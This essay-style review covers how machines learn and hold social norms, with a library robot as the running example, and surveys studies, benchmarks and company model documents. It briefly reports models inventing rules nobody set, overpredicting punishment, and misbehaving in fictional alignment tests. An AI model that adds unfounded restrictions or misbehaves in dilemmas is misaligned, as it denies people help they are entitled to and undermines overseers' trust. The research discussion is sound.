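Partington and colleagues tested whether the size principle also applies to how people learn whom a rule covers. For example, a library may forbid visitors to go behind the desk but allow staff to. They showed 480 adults an island with about 100 inhabitants. In three versions of the island, everyone belonged to one of two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks, and in a fourth there was only one group. About 35% of each group wore a ribbon. Participants then saw a video in which four ribbon-wearers, all from one group, were each described as breaking a rule. They judged whether the rule also applied to ribbon-wearers from the same group, from the other group and from off the island.

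| Violators' group as a share of the island | Rule covers only that group | Rule covers everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 54% | 24% |
| 50% | 45% | 37% |
| 80% | 43% | 44% |
| 100% | 19% | 71% |

The other answers in the table fell in between. As predicted, people were most likely to infer a narrow rule when the four violators came from a small group, because that would be a strange coincidence if the rule covered everyone.

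But the effect was much weaker than the principle implies. If the four violators were independent random draws, the fact that all four came from one group would favour the narrow rule by 625 to 1 (5⁴) when that group made up 20% of the island, but by only about 2.4 to 1 when it made up 80%. Yet the share of narrow answers was just eleven percentage points lower in the 80% condition. Partington and colleagues conclude that people may lean towards rules that cover everyone. Participants may also have thought that the experimenter picked the four examples deliberately, in which case it would be no coincidence that they all came from one group.

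In a second study, with 120 children, seven- and eight-year-olds took the size of the group into account. Five- and six-year-olds tended to apply the rule to everyone, whatever the group's size.

### What the statistics leave out

The size principle describes how a learner chooses between rules they have already thought of. To compare "do not put" with "do not let", a learner needs the ideas of an agent, a cause and an omission, and the account does not explain where these come from. Someone who believes in an inborn moral grammar can accept all the statistics and say that the grammar supplies the candidate rules. The experiments with adults cannot settle this, because adults already have the concepts.

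The gap matters less for a robot, whose designer can supply the candidate rules. But if the designer leaves out the correct rule, the robot may become confident in a wrong one. For example, if the real rule is that nobody may put *old* books on the floor, and the robot cannot represent a book's age, more examples will not help it find that rule.

*Learning social rules* raises a different objection, that learning a rule is not the same as understanding its purpose. If the library keeps books off the floor so that nobody trips, a reader who leaves one there defeats the purpose just as much as one who drops it. A learner who considered the rule's purpose might choose the broad version despite the 27 to 1 odds against it. People consider purposes when they judge queue-jumping, so the size principle is at most part of how they learn.

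May adds that the evidence in this account is mostly what parents and society treat as a violation, which is not always a good guide to ethics, so a child could reason flawlessly and still learn a community's prejudices. May also points out that many everyday wrongs are omissions, such as not repaying a debt or not washing the dishes, so a theory of learning has to explain broad rules as well as narrow ones.

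People also learn from what happens after they choose. Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025), in *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, gave 2,328 people 13 realistic dilemmas in which following a moral rule led to one choice and weighing costs and benefits led to the other. Participants saw the consequences of each choice before facing the next dilemma, and they shifted towards whichever approach had been working better. They were learning when to trust rules rather than what the rules are, but the result suggests that adults don't simply accept the rules they grew up with.

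### Telling a norm from a preference

A machine can also learn by watching. In reinforcement learning, a machine learns which actions earn rewards. In inverse reinforcement learning, it observes others and works out which rewards would explain their behaviour. Researchers have proposed this as a way to give machines human values without writing the values down.

The difficulty is that different rewards can explain the same behaviour. Suppose a reader waits five minutes at the desk instead of walking to the front, and each minute of waiting costs 1 unit. Let e be how much the reader enjoys queuing and p the penalty the reader attaches to jumping the queue. Waiting is the better choice if:

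e − 5 > −p, which is the same as e + p > 5

A reader who loves queues (e = 6, p = 0) and one who follows a norm (e = 0, p = 6) will both wait. If the robot concludes that readers wait because they love queues, it may join queues when it doesn't need anything. It also won't be able to explain why a reader objects when someone jumps the queue at another desk, where the reader has nothing to lose.

In *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020) argue that reinforcement learning in general has the same problem, because without further distinctions the machine's rewards don't separate what individuals want from what a community demands. Some methods look for behaviour that is common across many people, which filters out one reader's quirks but not a widespread preference for window seats. Differences in people's roles can also mislead a machine.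 In an example from the 2019 paper by Malle and colleagues, a machine watches a classroom and concludes that the teacher is breaking the norms the students follow.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, build the distinction in from the start. Their simulated agents assume that everyone has individual desires but that most people comply with one shared set of norms. For a single possible norm, an agent's reward for an action that would break it is:

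R′ = R − P × C

An agent should avoid an action if the penalty it attaches to breaking a norm, multiplied by the probability it gives to the norm's existence, is greater than what it would gain. If an agent gains 1 from taking an apple and sets the penalty at 10, it should leave the apple alone once it thinks a norm against taking it is more than 10% likely. In practice, the agents use shortcuts. They either follow every norm whose probability passes a threshold, or pick a set of norms at random according to the probabilities and follow it for a while.

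The agents live beside an orchard and a river, and gather apples, which grow back more slowly as the river gets more polluted. Coloured areas mark each agent's territory, though nothing physically stops the others from entering. The possible norms include prohibitions, such as not taking apples from someone else's territory, and obligations with a deadline. For example, once more than 30% of the river is polluted, agents in the role of cleaner must clean it within 20 steps.

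A newcomer learns norms by comparing what others do with what they would do if they cared only about their own desires. If an agent walks past ripe apples in another's territory, the newcomer judges it more likely that a norm forbids taking them. The newcomer can detect a prohibition that people obey only by knowing what they would otherwise have done.

Suppose ten readers in the library each need a pencil and pass an open bag with one in it, but none of them takes it. Each might take the pencil 50% of the time if there is no norm against it, and 5% of the time if there is. Each reader who leaves it is then evidence for the norm by a ratio of 0.95 to 0.5, and all ten together give a ratio of about 613 to 1. A robot that had assigned the norm a 1% probability would now assign it about 86%. If none of the readers had needed a pencil, the robot would have learned almost nothing about the norm.

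Each agent assumes that the others know the norms for certain. This isn't always true, but it keeps the calculation manageable because the agent doesn't have to infer what the others believe about the norms. The agents learned from orders of magnitude less experience than methods that form habits from sanctions need. Norms also survived when novices replaced experienced agents, and groups without agreed norms could converge on a shared set by learning from one another.

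The agents had advantages that a robot would lack. They could see everything the others did, they had a reasonably accurate model of one another, and the researchers had told them what form the rules could take. A robot that misjudged people's desires could infer norms that don't exist. If it assumed that everyone wanted the seat nearest the door and saw readers walk past it to the window, it would conclude that a norm kept them from sitting there.

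### Learning arbitrary norms

Language models have read about so many norms that it is hard to tell whether they can learn a new one. *NormAct* tested whether models act on familiar norms that nobody has mentioned. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead used 50 deliberately arbitrary norms, so that a model could not know them in advance. One requires people to leave by the left door, another requires them to move only on even-numbered turns, and several require a queue with a particular zigzag or bend.

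Each test begins in a simulated café with six to ten characters, one of them a newcomer that the model controls. The newcomer has 200 steps to pursue its own goals and work out the norm. Nearly all the other characters follow the norm, but one ignores it, so that the newcomer can see violations. Whoever breaks the norm gets a red cross for one step. The model writes down its belief about the norm as it goes.

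The researchers then hold that belief fixed and run six new episodes, three in the café and three in another place, such as a bank or a library. The newcomer has to reach a target and then leave, and the shortest route always breaks the norm. Joint success means doing both without ever breaking the norm.

| Who controlled the newcomer | Joint success in the café | Joint success in a new place |
|---|---|---|
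| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| People, best result for each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did more than twice as well when told the norm, so its main difficulty was finding the norm rather than following it. The models had some success with very little experience, whereas the better of two conventional reinforcement learners reached only 12.7% in the café after training on each norm separately for a million steps.

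The 88.0% figure for people uses only the best result on each norm, because Li and colleagues wanted to check that the tasks were solvable, not to measure typical human ability. Fifty people each attempted two of the 25 norms, so about four people attempted each norm. If each attempt either succeeded or failed, with a 41% chance of success, at least one of the four would succeed about 88% of the time. The table therefore doesn't show that people are better at this than Opus 5.

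The models' beliefs improved most after the models themselves were sanctioned, less after they saw someone else sanctioned, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol came to believe that characters had to stay more than six squares away from members of other groups. Between steps 40 and 96, other characters broke this supposed rule 173 times without being sanctioned. The model gave up the belief only when it was sanctioned for a move of its own.

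Since every violation in NormGym brings a sanction, a single unpunished counterexample should have been enough to rule out a proposed norm. People in real communities let many violations pass, but even if only one violation in ten brought a sanction, the chance of 173 independent violations all going unpunished would be about one in 80 million.

The set-up may explain part of this weakness. The prompt stated in words when the newcomer had been sanctioned, while other characters' sanctions appeared as crosses in an image. The model's memory held the last ten steps and up to five earlier steps that had brought a sanction. For each step, it recorded where the others stood and whether the newcomer had been sanctioned, but not whether the others had. Giving the model an equally clear written record of everyone's sanctions would show how much of the difference came from presentation.

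The models could tell norms from habits, at least some of the time. Li and colleagues took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had mastered and gave all the other characters an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every step. Nobody was sanctioned for skipping it. The model still scored perfectly on six of the eight norms, which it could not have done by copying everything it saw.

The models also tended to invent extra rules. In Opus 5's final beliefs, 43% of the separate rules had no basis in the real norm. In one case, it correctly described a bent queue but added areas to avoid and a special route to the exit. A library robot with beliefs like these might seem well behaved until someone needed help in a part of the room that it wrongly believed was off limits.

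Training helped only a little. Li and colleagues trained a small model on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. Its joint success on those 17 rose from 0% to at most 13.7%, and the trained model still hardly changed its beliefs after watching others. A larger model might benefit more, and the models in the table are no longer the newest, so these scores don't show what the best current systems can do.

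Arbitrary norms prevent a model from relying on what it has read, but they also prevent it from inferring norms from their purpose, as people do. Most library rules have a purpose, so someone who knows that readers need quiet can guess several of them, though not an arbitrary rule such as queuing in a zigzag. NormGym is therefore a good test of how well a model learns local customs, but it may underestimate how well the model would learn norms that have a purpose.

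### Starting with some norms

A robot that had to be sanctioned to learn not to open other people's bags would have to open someone's bag first. Malle and colleagues therefore recommended in 2019 that designers give a robot a starting set of norms, which it can extend by watching, taking instruction and asking for advice. In their 2020 proposal, researchers first ask community members which norms apply in each setting. The software then plays a game in which it proposes actions and people correct them, and later practises in virtual reality. Researchers put it into a physical robot only when it reliably follows the norms.

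The robot's starting set of norms for the library should be mainly prohibitions, since it can learn these by watching only if it sees a violation or knows what people would otherwise have done. It could learn where the queue begins by watching for a few minutes. It would do better to ask about a rule such as leaving coats at the door, because it might think people do this just for comfort.

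## The forms in which machines hold norms

A designer who gives the library robot a starting set of norms has to choose a form for them. The norms could be formulas in logic, entries in a large collection, tendencies that a model has learned from human judgements, or a written document that guides a general language model. Whatever the form, the robot should notice when the rule against eating in the library applies, act on it, handle conflicts and exceptions, state it, and revise it.

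### Rules in logic

Olson (2025), in *A Formal Theory of Norms*, a doctoral thesis in computer science, writes each norm as an evaluation, a behaviour and a context. The library rule becomes:

Impermissible(eating, in a library)

By implication, the rule against eating in a library also covers more specific cases, such as eating an apple there on a Monday. Requirements extend to more general cases instead. If visitors must bring a pencil, they must bring something to write with, but they need not bring a red pencil. Both patterns follow from the principle that whatever a requirement implies is also required. A ban on eating is a requirement not to eat, which implies not eating apples.

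These implications let a program find conflicts between statements about different things. Suppose the librarian says "do not eat in the library" on Monday and "you may eat apples in the library" on Tuesday. The program infers that apples are now allowed and other food is not. If the librarian had reversed the order, the later, broader ban would have cancelled the permission. But a broad permission does not cancel an earlier, narrower ban, so if the librarian bans nuts and later allows eating, nuts remain forbidden.

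Olson assumes that people who contradict themselves have changed their minds, or that the listener inferred too much from what they said first. This works well for personal preferences but less well for rules in a library. A librarian who repeats "no eating" to a school group probably doesn't mean to withdraw an earlier permission to eat apples. Under Olson's assumption, a reader whose laptop the librarian had approved would also lose her permission as soon as the library banned electronic devices.

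Olson built the method into SocialBot, a program that tells members of a university department about one another's tastes, with their permission. SocialBot answered correctly in all 1,536 artificial dialogues, which covered every type of conflict in the theory. This shows that the program follows the theory, but not that the theory matches what people mean, because Olson and a colleague wrote the correct answers. By default, SocialBot shares nothing, which is a form of residual prohibition. For harmless acts such as sitting on a couch, Olson recommends the opposite default.

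Olson's program can read norms from simple English, which addresses the usual objection to rules in logic, that an expert has to write them all. Given "you should not eat in the library", it fills separate slots for the evaluation, the behaviour and the place. It recognised 48 of 50 sentences that stated norms and represented all 48 correctly. It also mistook two of 55 other sentences for norms, including "Jack was reading on the airplane." These were the training sentences, so the results don't show how well the program would read new ones.

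Even so, someone has to state each norm and its context. The robot also needs enough background knowledge to connect the norm to what it is doing. A robot that carries a sandwich to a reader is not eating, so the formula doesn't stop it unless another rule covers helping someone else eat. Alcaraz adds that the reasons for exceptions may be even harder to write by hand than the norms.

A program that accepts whatever norms people teach it will learn bad ones too. Olson tested this with 109 cases from studies in Turiel's tradition, set in an "Inverted World" whose inhabitants had reversed every norm. They taught, for example, that people should hit one another and slurp soup straight from the bowl. One version of the program learned only from these statements and adopted all 34 reversed moral norms. A second version also had seven moral axioms, such as bans on harming people and on lying. It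 adopted only 6 of the reversed moral norms, but 74 of the 75 reversed conventions.

All six failures involved the duty to help others, the only axiom that was a requirement. Since requirements extend only to more general behaviour, the program could infer from "help others" that it should do something social, but not that it should help an injured person. It therefore did not reject the inhabitants' instruction not to help. The program judged all 27 cases that rested on prohibitions correctly. But Olson had added 120 facts and 20 rules to its background knowledge, and it might do worse with acts that these additions don't cover. Olson also concedes that the axioms need refining, since a surgeon harms a willing patient to treat them.

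Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner, which adds up the weights of broken norms, belongs to the same family. Its norms are as easy to inspect as Olson's, but it settles conflicts by importance, while Olson's method follows the more recent or more specific statement. A robot needs both methods, because it can use recency to work out whether apples are still allowed, but it has to weigh importance to decide whether to break the rule for a reader who is about to faint.

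### Collections of norms

Researchers can pay many people to write a few norms each instead of writing every norm themselves. Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020), in *Social Chemistry 101*, gathered 292,000 "rules of thumb" this way, starting from 104,000 one-sentence situations. About 62,000 of the situations were titles of posts on two Reddit forums, one for confessions and one where people ask whether they behaved badly. The rest came from short stories and an advice column.

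Workers read a situation and wrote between one and five rules that it brought to mind, as if explaining the basics of good conduct to a five-year-old. Each rule had to combine an action with a judgement, as in "It is rude to run a blender at 5am." The rules for one situation could support different judgements of it. When the situation was punching a friend who stole something, workers wrote that it is unacceptable to injure a person and that it is OK to want revenge.

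Workers then labelled the rules along twelve dimensions. These included how many people would probably agree, how much cultural pressure there is for or against the action, whether it is legal, and which moral foundation it involves. A library entry in this form might read:

- **Situation:** eating my lunch in the library
- **Rule:** It's rude to eat in a library.
- **Who should follow it:** the narrator
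- **Judgement of the action:** bad
- **Expected agreement:** most people
- **Cultural pressure:** against
- **Legality:** legal

Keeping these labels separate is useful because Forbes and colleagues found actions that workers considered morally good or bad but under no cultural pressure, and morally neutral actions under strong pressure. However, the labels record what workers think others believe and demand, and the workers may be mistaken. The workers described English-speaking North America, and their starting material was mostly about quarrels and guilty secrets. People rarely write to advice columns about the most ordinary norms, such as waiting your turn at a library desk, so a collection like this probably covers them thinly.

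The entry also leaves the context inside the sentence. A program cannot determine from "It's rude to eat in a library" whether the rule covers staff in their own kitchen. In *NormBank*, Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) made the context explicit. They gave each worker a behaviour and a setting, then asked for circumstances in which the behaviour would be expected, okay or unexpected. Workers built these circumstances from constraints on the environment and on people's roles, attributes (such as age) and other activities. This produced 155,423 norms, with an average of 2.6 constraints each.

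The table shows one of their entries, about spitting, beside two invented ones for the library.

| | NormBank's entry | Library rule | Library exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | dentist's office | library | library |
| Behaviour | spit | eat | eat |
| Label | unexpected | unexpected | okay |
| Constraints | the person is a dentist, or is a patient who is checking in | the person is a visitor | the person is a guest at a library party |

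The entry about spitting makes an exception for a patient who is rinsing their mouth. Such exceptions are hard to derive from simpler norms. Ziems and colleagues point out that it is typically okay for a waiter to drink soda, and okay to drink soda while working, but not okay for a waiter to drink soda while working. A program that combined the first two norms would get the third wrong, so somebody has to record the third separately.

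The label "expected" can mean that a behaviour is required by duty or merely that it is very likely, and "unexpected" can mean forbidden or merely rare. In a library, reading is expected because it is common, while returning books is expected because it is a duty. Wearing a wedding dress there is unexpected, though nobody forbids it. By the definition of Malle and colleagues, the labels conflate prevalence with normative demand, so a robot could not infer either from them.

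Quality is also uneven. When other people checked a sample, a majority judged only 55% of the situations fully correct. Some disagreements came from differences in knowledge. One worker knew that Cambodians honour their ancestors at New Year, while another marked this as unexpected. If a robot retrieved five entries and each independently had a 55% chance of being correct, all five would be correct only about 5% of the time. This may be one reason five retrieved entries barely helped the planner in the *NormAct* experiments.

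Ziems and colleagues also used the collection to train small language models to label new cases. The best was right 75.4% of the time on combinations of setting and behaviour not seen in training. Such a model could fill gaps in the collection, but a robot would still need something else to recognise the situation, choose the relevant entry and act on it. The researchers describe the norms as observations of social life and require users of the data to accept that it is not advice.

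### Delphi and the problem of verdicts

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), by Jiang and colleagues, introduced Delphi, a language model that gave moral judgements on whatever people typed in. The researchers trained it on 1.7 million judgements from existing collections, including *Social Chemistry 101*. Asked about eating in a library, a model of this kind might answer "it's rude." It has no separate record of this rule that somebody could read or correct, because what it has learned is spread over billions of adjustable numbers.

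People accepted about 92% of Delphi's answers to questions that were not in its training data. They accepted about 52% of the answers from GPT-3, a general language model of the time that had no such training. But the test questions came from the same collections as Delphi's training data, so they had much the same style and subjects.

Delphi was much less dependable on other questions. *Can a Machine Learn Morality?* (2021), by Cade Metz of the New York Times, describes a test by Joseph Austerweil, who also worked with Malle on the photograph experiments. Delphi classed killing one person to save 100 others as acceptable, but not killing one to save 101. It also had trouble with context. Ziems and colleagues report that Delphi classed it as inappropriate to yell and clench one's fists, which people do on roller coasters, and to ask someone about their sex life, which doctors do at check-ups.

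*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) argues that the Delphi project confused describing people's moral judgements with making them. This deeper objection would apply even if every answer had matched majority opinion. Someone who describes a community expects its members to disagree, but Delphi turned their disagreements into a single answer, such as "it's wrong", which reads as a verdict. The critics also noted that "judge" was the last of the four stages Jiang and colleagues had set out for a machine ethics system.

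Jiang and colleagues replied that Delphi was a research prototype that described people's judgements, and that nobody should use it for moral advice. They added warnings to the public demonstration. They also argued that AI systems already make choices with moral consequences, so researchers need to find out how well machines can learn people's norms.

The reply is a fair defence of the research, but it doesn't address the form of Delphi's answers, which could have included how many people object to an act and who they are. Even with a perfect description of opinion, a robot would still have to decide whether to deliver the sandwich. If half the readers in a library object to food and half don't, someone has to decide whose view counts. That is usually the librarian, but Delphi had no way to record who has that authority.

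Delphi is now mainly of historical interest. In 2022 Valentina Pyatkin and colleagues developed ClarifyDelphi, which generates questions about missing circumstances before anyone judges the case. Since then, general language models have largely replaced models trained only on moral judgements. The general models were trained on far more text about norms, and they can use a description of the circumstances, follow a local rule and give reasons.

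### How much general models know

Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) compared such models with individual people in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*. They combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview. They had 555 Americans each rate how appropriate the behaviour was in 50 of the scenarios, from 0 to 9, and asked language models to estimate the average rating for every scenario.

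GPT-4.5's estimates were off by 0.68 points on average, and all 555 participants were further than that from the group average. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each did better than at least 96% of participants, even when the researchers rounded the models' estimates to whole numbers to match the participants' scale.

The comparison favours the models because they predicted the average, while people gave their own ratings. Someone who doesn't mind food in libraries may still know that others do. Strimling and colleagues reply that a rating of appropriateness is largely a report of what one's community thinks. That is plausible, but asking people to predict the average too would settle the question. The result is still strong evidence that text alone can teach a model what Americans think of everyday behaviour.

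The models also made some of the same mistakes. People rated reading in church at 6.43, probably because they thought of hymn books and scripture. GPT-4.5 rated it at 2.73, and two of the other three models also rated it too low. All four rated mumbling at the cinema too low, although mumbling is the considerate way to talk there. Across all the scenarios, the correlation between any two models' errors was between 0.29 and 0.60, so a robot's designer can't rely on a second model to catch the first one's mistakes.

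Models are much less accurate about how norms differ between countries. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared four models' estimates with the survey of 90 societies. The estimates varied less than half as much between societies as the real ratings did. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behaviour, with average correlations between 0.23 and 0.33. They did best on kissing and flirting and poorly on ordinary behaviour such as talking or reading a newspaper, which matters most in a library.

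Asking in the local language helped a little, but none of the models reproduced the measured difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, in either English or Arabic. When Eriksson and colleagues named no country, the answers were generally closest to those the models gave for the United States. A robot in Algiers would therefore need to learn local norms from the people around it. The study doesn't show how well models newer than these four do.

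A model may also correctly classify an act as inappropriate but mispredict how people respond to it. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) reports that language models overpredicted how much people punish and intervene, whereas people tended to prefer restraint. A robot that relied on such predictions might reprimand a reader for eating a biscuit when everyone else in the room would say nothing.

### Guidance in a written document

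A model can know what most people think without knowing which norms to follow itself. Companies now set out those norms in long documents. Anthropic published a constitution for its model Claude in January 2026, and OpenAI revised its Model Spec in December 2025. Both documents separate firm limits from defaults and leave much to judgement, but they differ in where they place the boundaries between these.

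| | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Firm limits | Seven "hard constraints", such as never helping anyone to build weapons that could kill large numbers of people | "Root" rules, which neither developers nor users can override |
| Defaults | Behaviour that businesses using Claude can adjust within Anthropic's limits, and users within the businesses' limits | Rules that a developer or user can override, and guidelines that the context alone can override |
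| Judgement | Most other decisions, in which Claude weighs likely harms and benefits | Unclear or conflicting instructions, which the model interprets by their likely purpose |

Anthropic says it generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, and it explains the reasons for most of what it asks of Claude. The seven hard constraints are the exception, because Claude is not supposed to weigh them against anything, however persuasive the argument. They restrict only Claude's own actions and do not give it goals to pursue, so Claude can always satisfy all seven by declining to act. They can therefore never conflict with one another in the sense that Malle and colleagues define. Anthropic accepts the drawback that Claude should keep to a constraint even when breaking it once would prevent more violations later.

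For less clear requests, Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the best way to respond to all of them. This method resembles the universalisation people seem to use when they judge queue-jumping. It has the same weakness, since the answer depends on how Claude describes the message.

OpenAI sorts rules into levels, mainly by who can change them. If two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one generally wins, much as in Olson's theory. A library that used such a model could put its food rule at the developer's level. A reader could then ask the robot to speak more slowly, but could not permit it to bring in a sandwich.

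In this form, the library's rule might read:

> Do not bring food into the reading room or help anyone eat there unless a librarian allows it, because crumbs attract insects that damage the books. If someone urgently needs to eat, help them first and tell the librarian afterwards.

These two sentences contain a default, the person who can lift it, its purpose and an exception. They also cover the sandwich that Olson's formula missed. But the robot has to decide for itself whether a baby's bottle counts as food and how hungry a reader has to be, and two copies of the same model might decide differently.

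The document can reach the model through its instructions or through training. The library would put its rule in the instructions the model receives each time it starts work, and could change the rule overnight. Anthropic also trains Claude on its constitution, so that Claude follows it even when the text isn't in its instructions. Norms learned in training are harder to revise, because deleting a sentence from the document doesn't undo the effect that training on it had on the model.

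### Whether the principles carry over

No document can describe every situation, so its value depends on whether a model applies the principles to cases it was not trained on. Kutasov and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using older Claude models. In one test, they gave a model fictional dilemmas in which it could misbehave.

A model trained on cases like those in the test misbehaved less in the test but did no better in separate audits. It had apparently learned how to act only in that kind of case. Other models were trained to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. This training was quite different from the test, because someone other than the model faced the dilemma, yet it nearly eliminated misbehaviour in the test. Training on documents about the constitution also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems that behave well.

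This suggests that a library robot that has practised refusing a hundred sandwiches may learn only to refuse sandwiches. It might do better if it also practised explaining to visitors why the library restricts food and helping them with awkward cases. However, the striking result comes from one test on older models, using fictional dilemmas.

In the more recent *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey, also of Anthropic, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the finding by Kutasov and colleagues that some methods generalize much better than others, since Lindsey was describing how such efforts often turn out. A designer can't assume that a model that has learned the reasons for a norm will act on them everywhere. The library should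 therefore test its robot on situations unlike those in its training, such as a reader who asks it to hide a flask of soup.

### The five tests applied

The table compares the forms when a robot uses each of them alone.

| Form | Notices when the norm applies | Acts on it | Handles conflicts and exceptions | States it | Revises it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in logic | Only where its stated contexts and background facts reach | Yes, if the planner checks every step | Yes, in the ways its designers foresaw | Yes, exactly | Yes, one statement at a time |
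| Collection of norms | Only if another program finds the right entry | No | Records some exceptions but doesn't settle conflicts | Yes, though many entries contain errors | Yes, entry by entry |
| Model trained on judgements | Only from a description someone gives it | No, it only gives verdicts | Inconsistently | Gives a verdict without the rule behind it | Only by further training |
| General model with a written document | Often when asked, less reliably in the middle of a task | Unreliably | Flexibly, but without guarantees | Yes, though the stated norm may not be what guides it | Easily in its instructions, with difficulty in its training |

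The entries for general models rest partly on the *NormAct* and *NormGym* results, which newer models may improve on.

Since the forms fail in different situations, a designer can combine them. Alcaraz's system pairs an agent that learns from rewards with a supervisor that holds explicit norms and determines which apply. The library robot could use a language model to recognise that a reader looks faint and that the package in its tray is a sandwich. It would then check its plan against a short list of formal rules before moving.

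The check would still depend on the language model's description. If the model described the sandwich as a parcel, the rule about food would not apply, and the robot would carry it in. The designer could reduce this risk by having a separate program identify what the robot is carrying. Ideally, that program would use a different kind of evidence, such as the label on the package, so that it would be less likely to make the same mistake as the model.

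## Does a machine need norms organised as people organise them?

The library robot could combine a language model with a short list of formal rules, although nobody believes that people hold their norms this way. Malle and colleagues argued in 2019 that a machine's norms should share the key properties of human ones. One can set out the case for this view in four steps:

1. Machines that act among people must follow those people's norms.
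2. Human norms have a definite structure: they differ in type and strength, belong to contexts and allow exceptions.
3. A machine whose norms lack this structure will misapply them or be unable to explain itself.
4. So a machine's norms should have this structure.

The conclusion follows if the three premises are true and if machines ought to apply norms correctly and explain what they do. Each premise is open to objection.

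### What people demand and what is right

Malle and colleagues claim that no human community can exist without norms, and infer that a community of people and machines will need them too. This is a reason for machines to have some norms, but it does not show that they should follow whatever norms they find, because some norms are unjust.

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) point out that people once considered slavery appropriate. They also mention a less extreme case, a 2017 study in which women were more likely than men to volunteer for unrewarding tasks, to be asked to do them, and to agree. If readers at the library usually asked a woman to clear away the cups after a meeting, a robot that learned from them whom to ask would do the same.

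Inferring "this is right" from "people here demand this" requires assuming that whatever a community demands is right, and slavery is a counterexample. More accurate measurement would not help, because a robot could know exactly how strongly every reader demanded something without knowing whether the demand was fair. Critics of Delphi similarly objected to treating common opinion as a moral verdict.

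Disagreement between people is a further problem. MINT Research's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025) summarises a paper by Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov on three ways of giving AI systems values: collecting many people's judgements, training on people's ratings of a model's answers, and training on written principles. They argue that when reasonable people disagree, none of these methods gives enough reason to believe the system's answer or enough political legitimacy to act on it.

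One reply is that a machine can follow norms by default without assuming that they are all just. A library robot can queue and whisper, but if it seems unfair that the same people always clear the cups, it can ask whoever is nearest instead, or tell the librarian about the pattern. It should be slow to impose its own view, because it may be wrong, and copies of the same model could repeat the mistake in every library.

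Leibo and colleagues offer some support for this reply. They see a society as people who disagree about fundamental matters but live together because norms and institutions keep their conflicts under control. On this view, a robot has a reason to respect a food rule its designers would not have chosen, just as a reader who voted against it does. That reason is much weaker when a norm keeps the peace by disadvantaging one group.

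The rest of the argument depends only on the weaker premise that machines should follow people's norms by default. The objection about unjust norms supports part of the argument, because a robot can criticise a norm only if it can distinguish what people demand from what would be best.

### Different norms for robots

"Those people's norms" could mean the norms people apply to one another or the norms they apply to machines. Markus Kneer calls a difference between the two a "value fork", according to a talk announcement from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development (*Seminar*, 2025). For example, people might want a human to follow a moral rule but want a machine in the same situation to do whatever has the best overall outcome.

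Many of the experiments use a version of the trolley problem in which four miners on a runaway train will die unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one other miner. Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, report three studies of a dilemma with the same numbers. People blamed a human more for acting than for doing nothing, but blamed a robot more for doing nothing. When a robot looked more human, their judgments of it were closer to their judgments of a person. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, found similar patterns of blame for robots in the United States and Japan.

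People can blame a human and a machine differently while holding both to the same norms. In *Moral Judgments*, Malle (2021) separates judgements about what someone should do from judgements about how much blame they deserve, which also take account of their reasons for acting. In the studies Malle reviews, people blamed humans and machines differently for the same decision but made similar judgements about what each should do. This may be because a person who cannot bring themselves to kill one miner to save others seems to have an excuse that a robot lacks.

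However, people do not always excuse humans for choosing not to act. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes a study about a military strike that could prevent a terrorist attack but might kill a child. Participants held a human pilot far more responsible for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but blamed artificial agents similarly for either choice.

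Earlier studies disagreed about whether people apply different norms to humans and robots. According to *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, people in one early set of experiments found the sacrifice more permissible for a robot than for a human. But Komatsu and colleagues found no difference in how wrong people judged the actions of humans and robots to be.

In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) ran a larger test in which 1,002 American adults each read one of four versions of the mine story.

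| Whose decision people judged | Diverting the train is permissible | The train should be diverted |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A robot that engineers had programmed | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers who programmed the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

People judged the repairman and the robot similarly, and the 5.6-point gap in the last column could be due to chance. Chen and Xie note that this agrees with thirteen studies that Malle and others published in 2025. In those studies, people applied similar norms to humans and robots but blamed humans less than robots for doing nothing.

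Fewer people accepted the sacrifice when the story mentioned the engineers. The drop was fairly clear compared with the story that mentioned the robot but not its makers. But people's judgments about what should happen did not differ reliably between either version with engineers and the version with the repairman, so the evidence that people hold designers to a stricter norm is only suggestive.

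Chen and Xie offer two explanations. People may object to turning a tragic exception into a standing rule, or to leaving such decisions to machines at all. They conclude that designers have three possible targets: how a person should act, how a machine should act, and how a designer should make a machine act. At the library, readers might forgive someone who once let a friend into the queue, but object if the library programmed its robots to let friends in.

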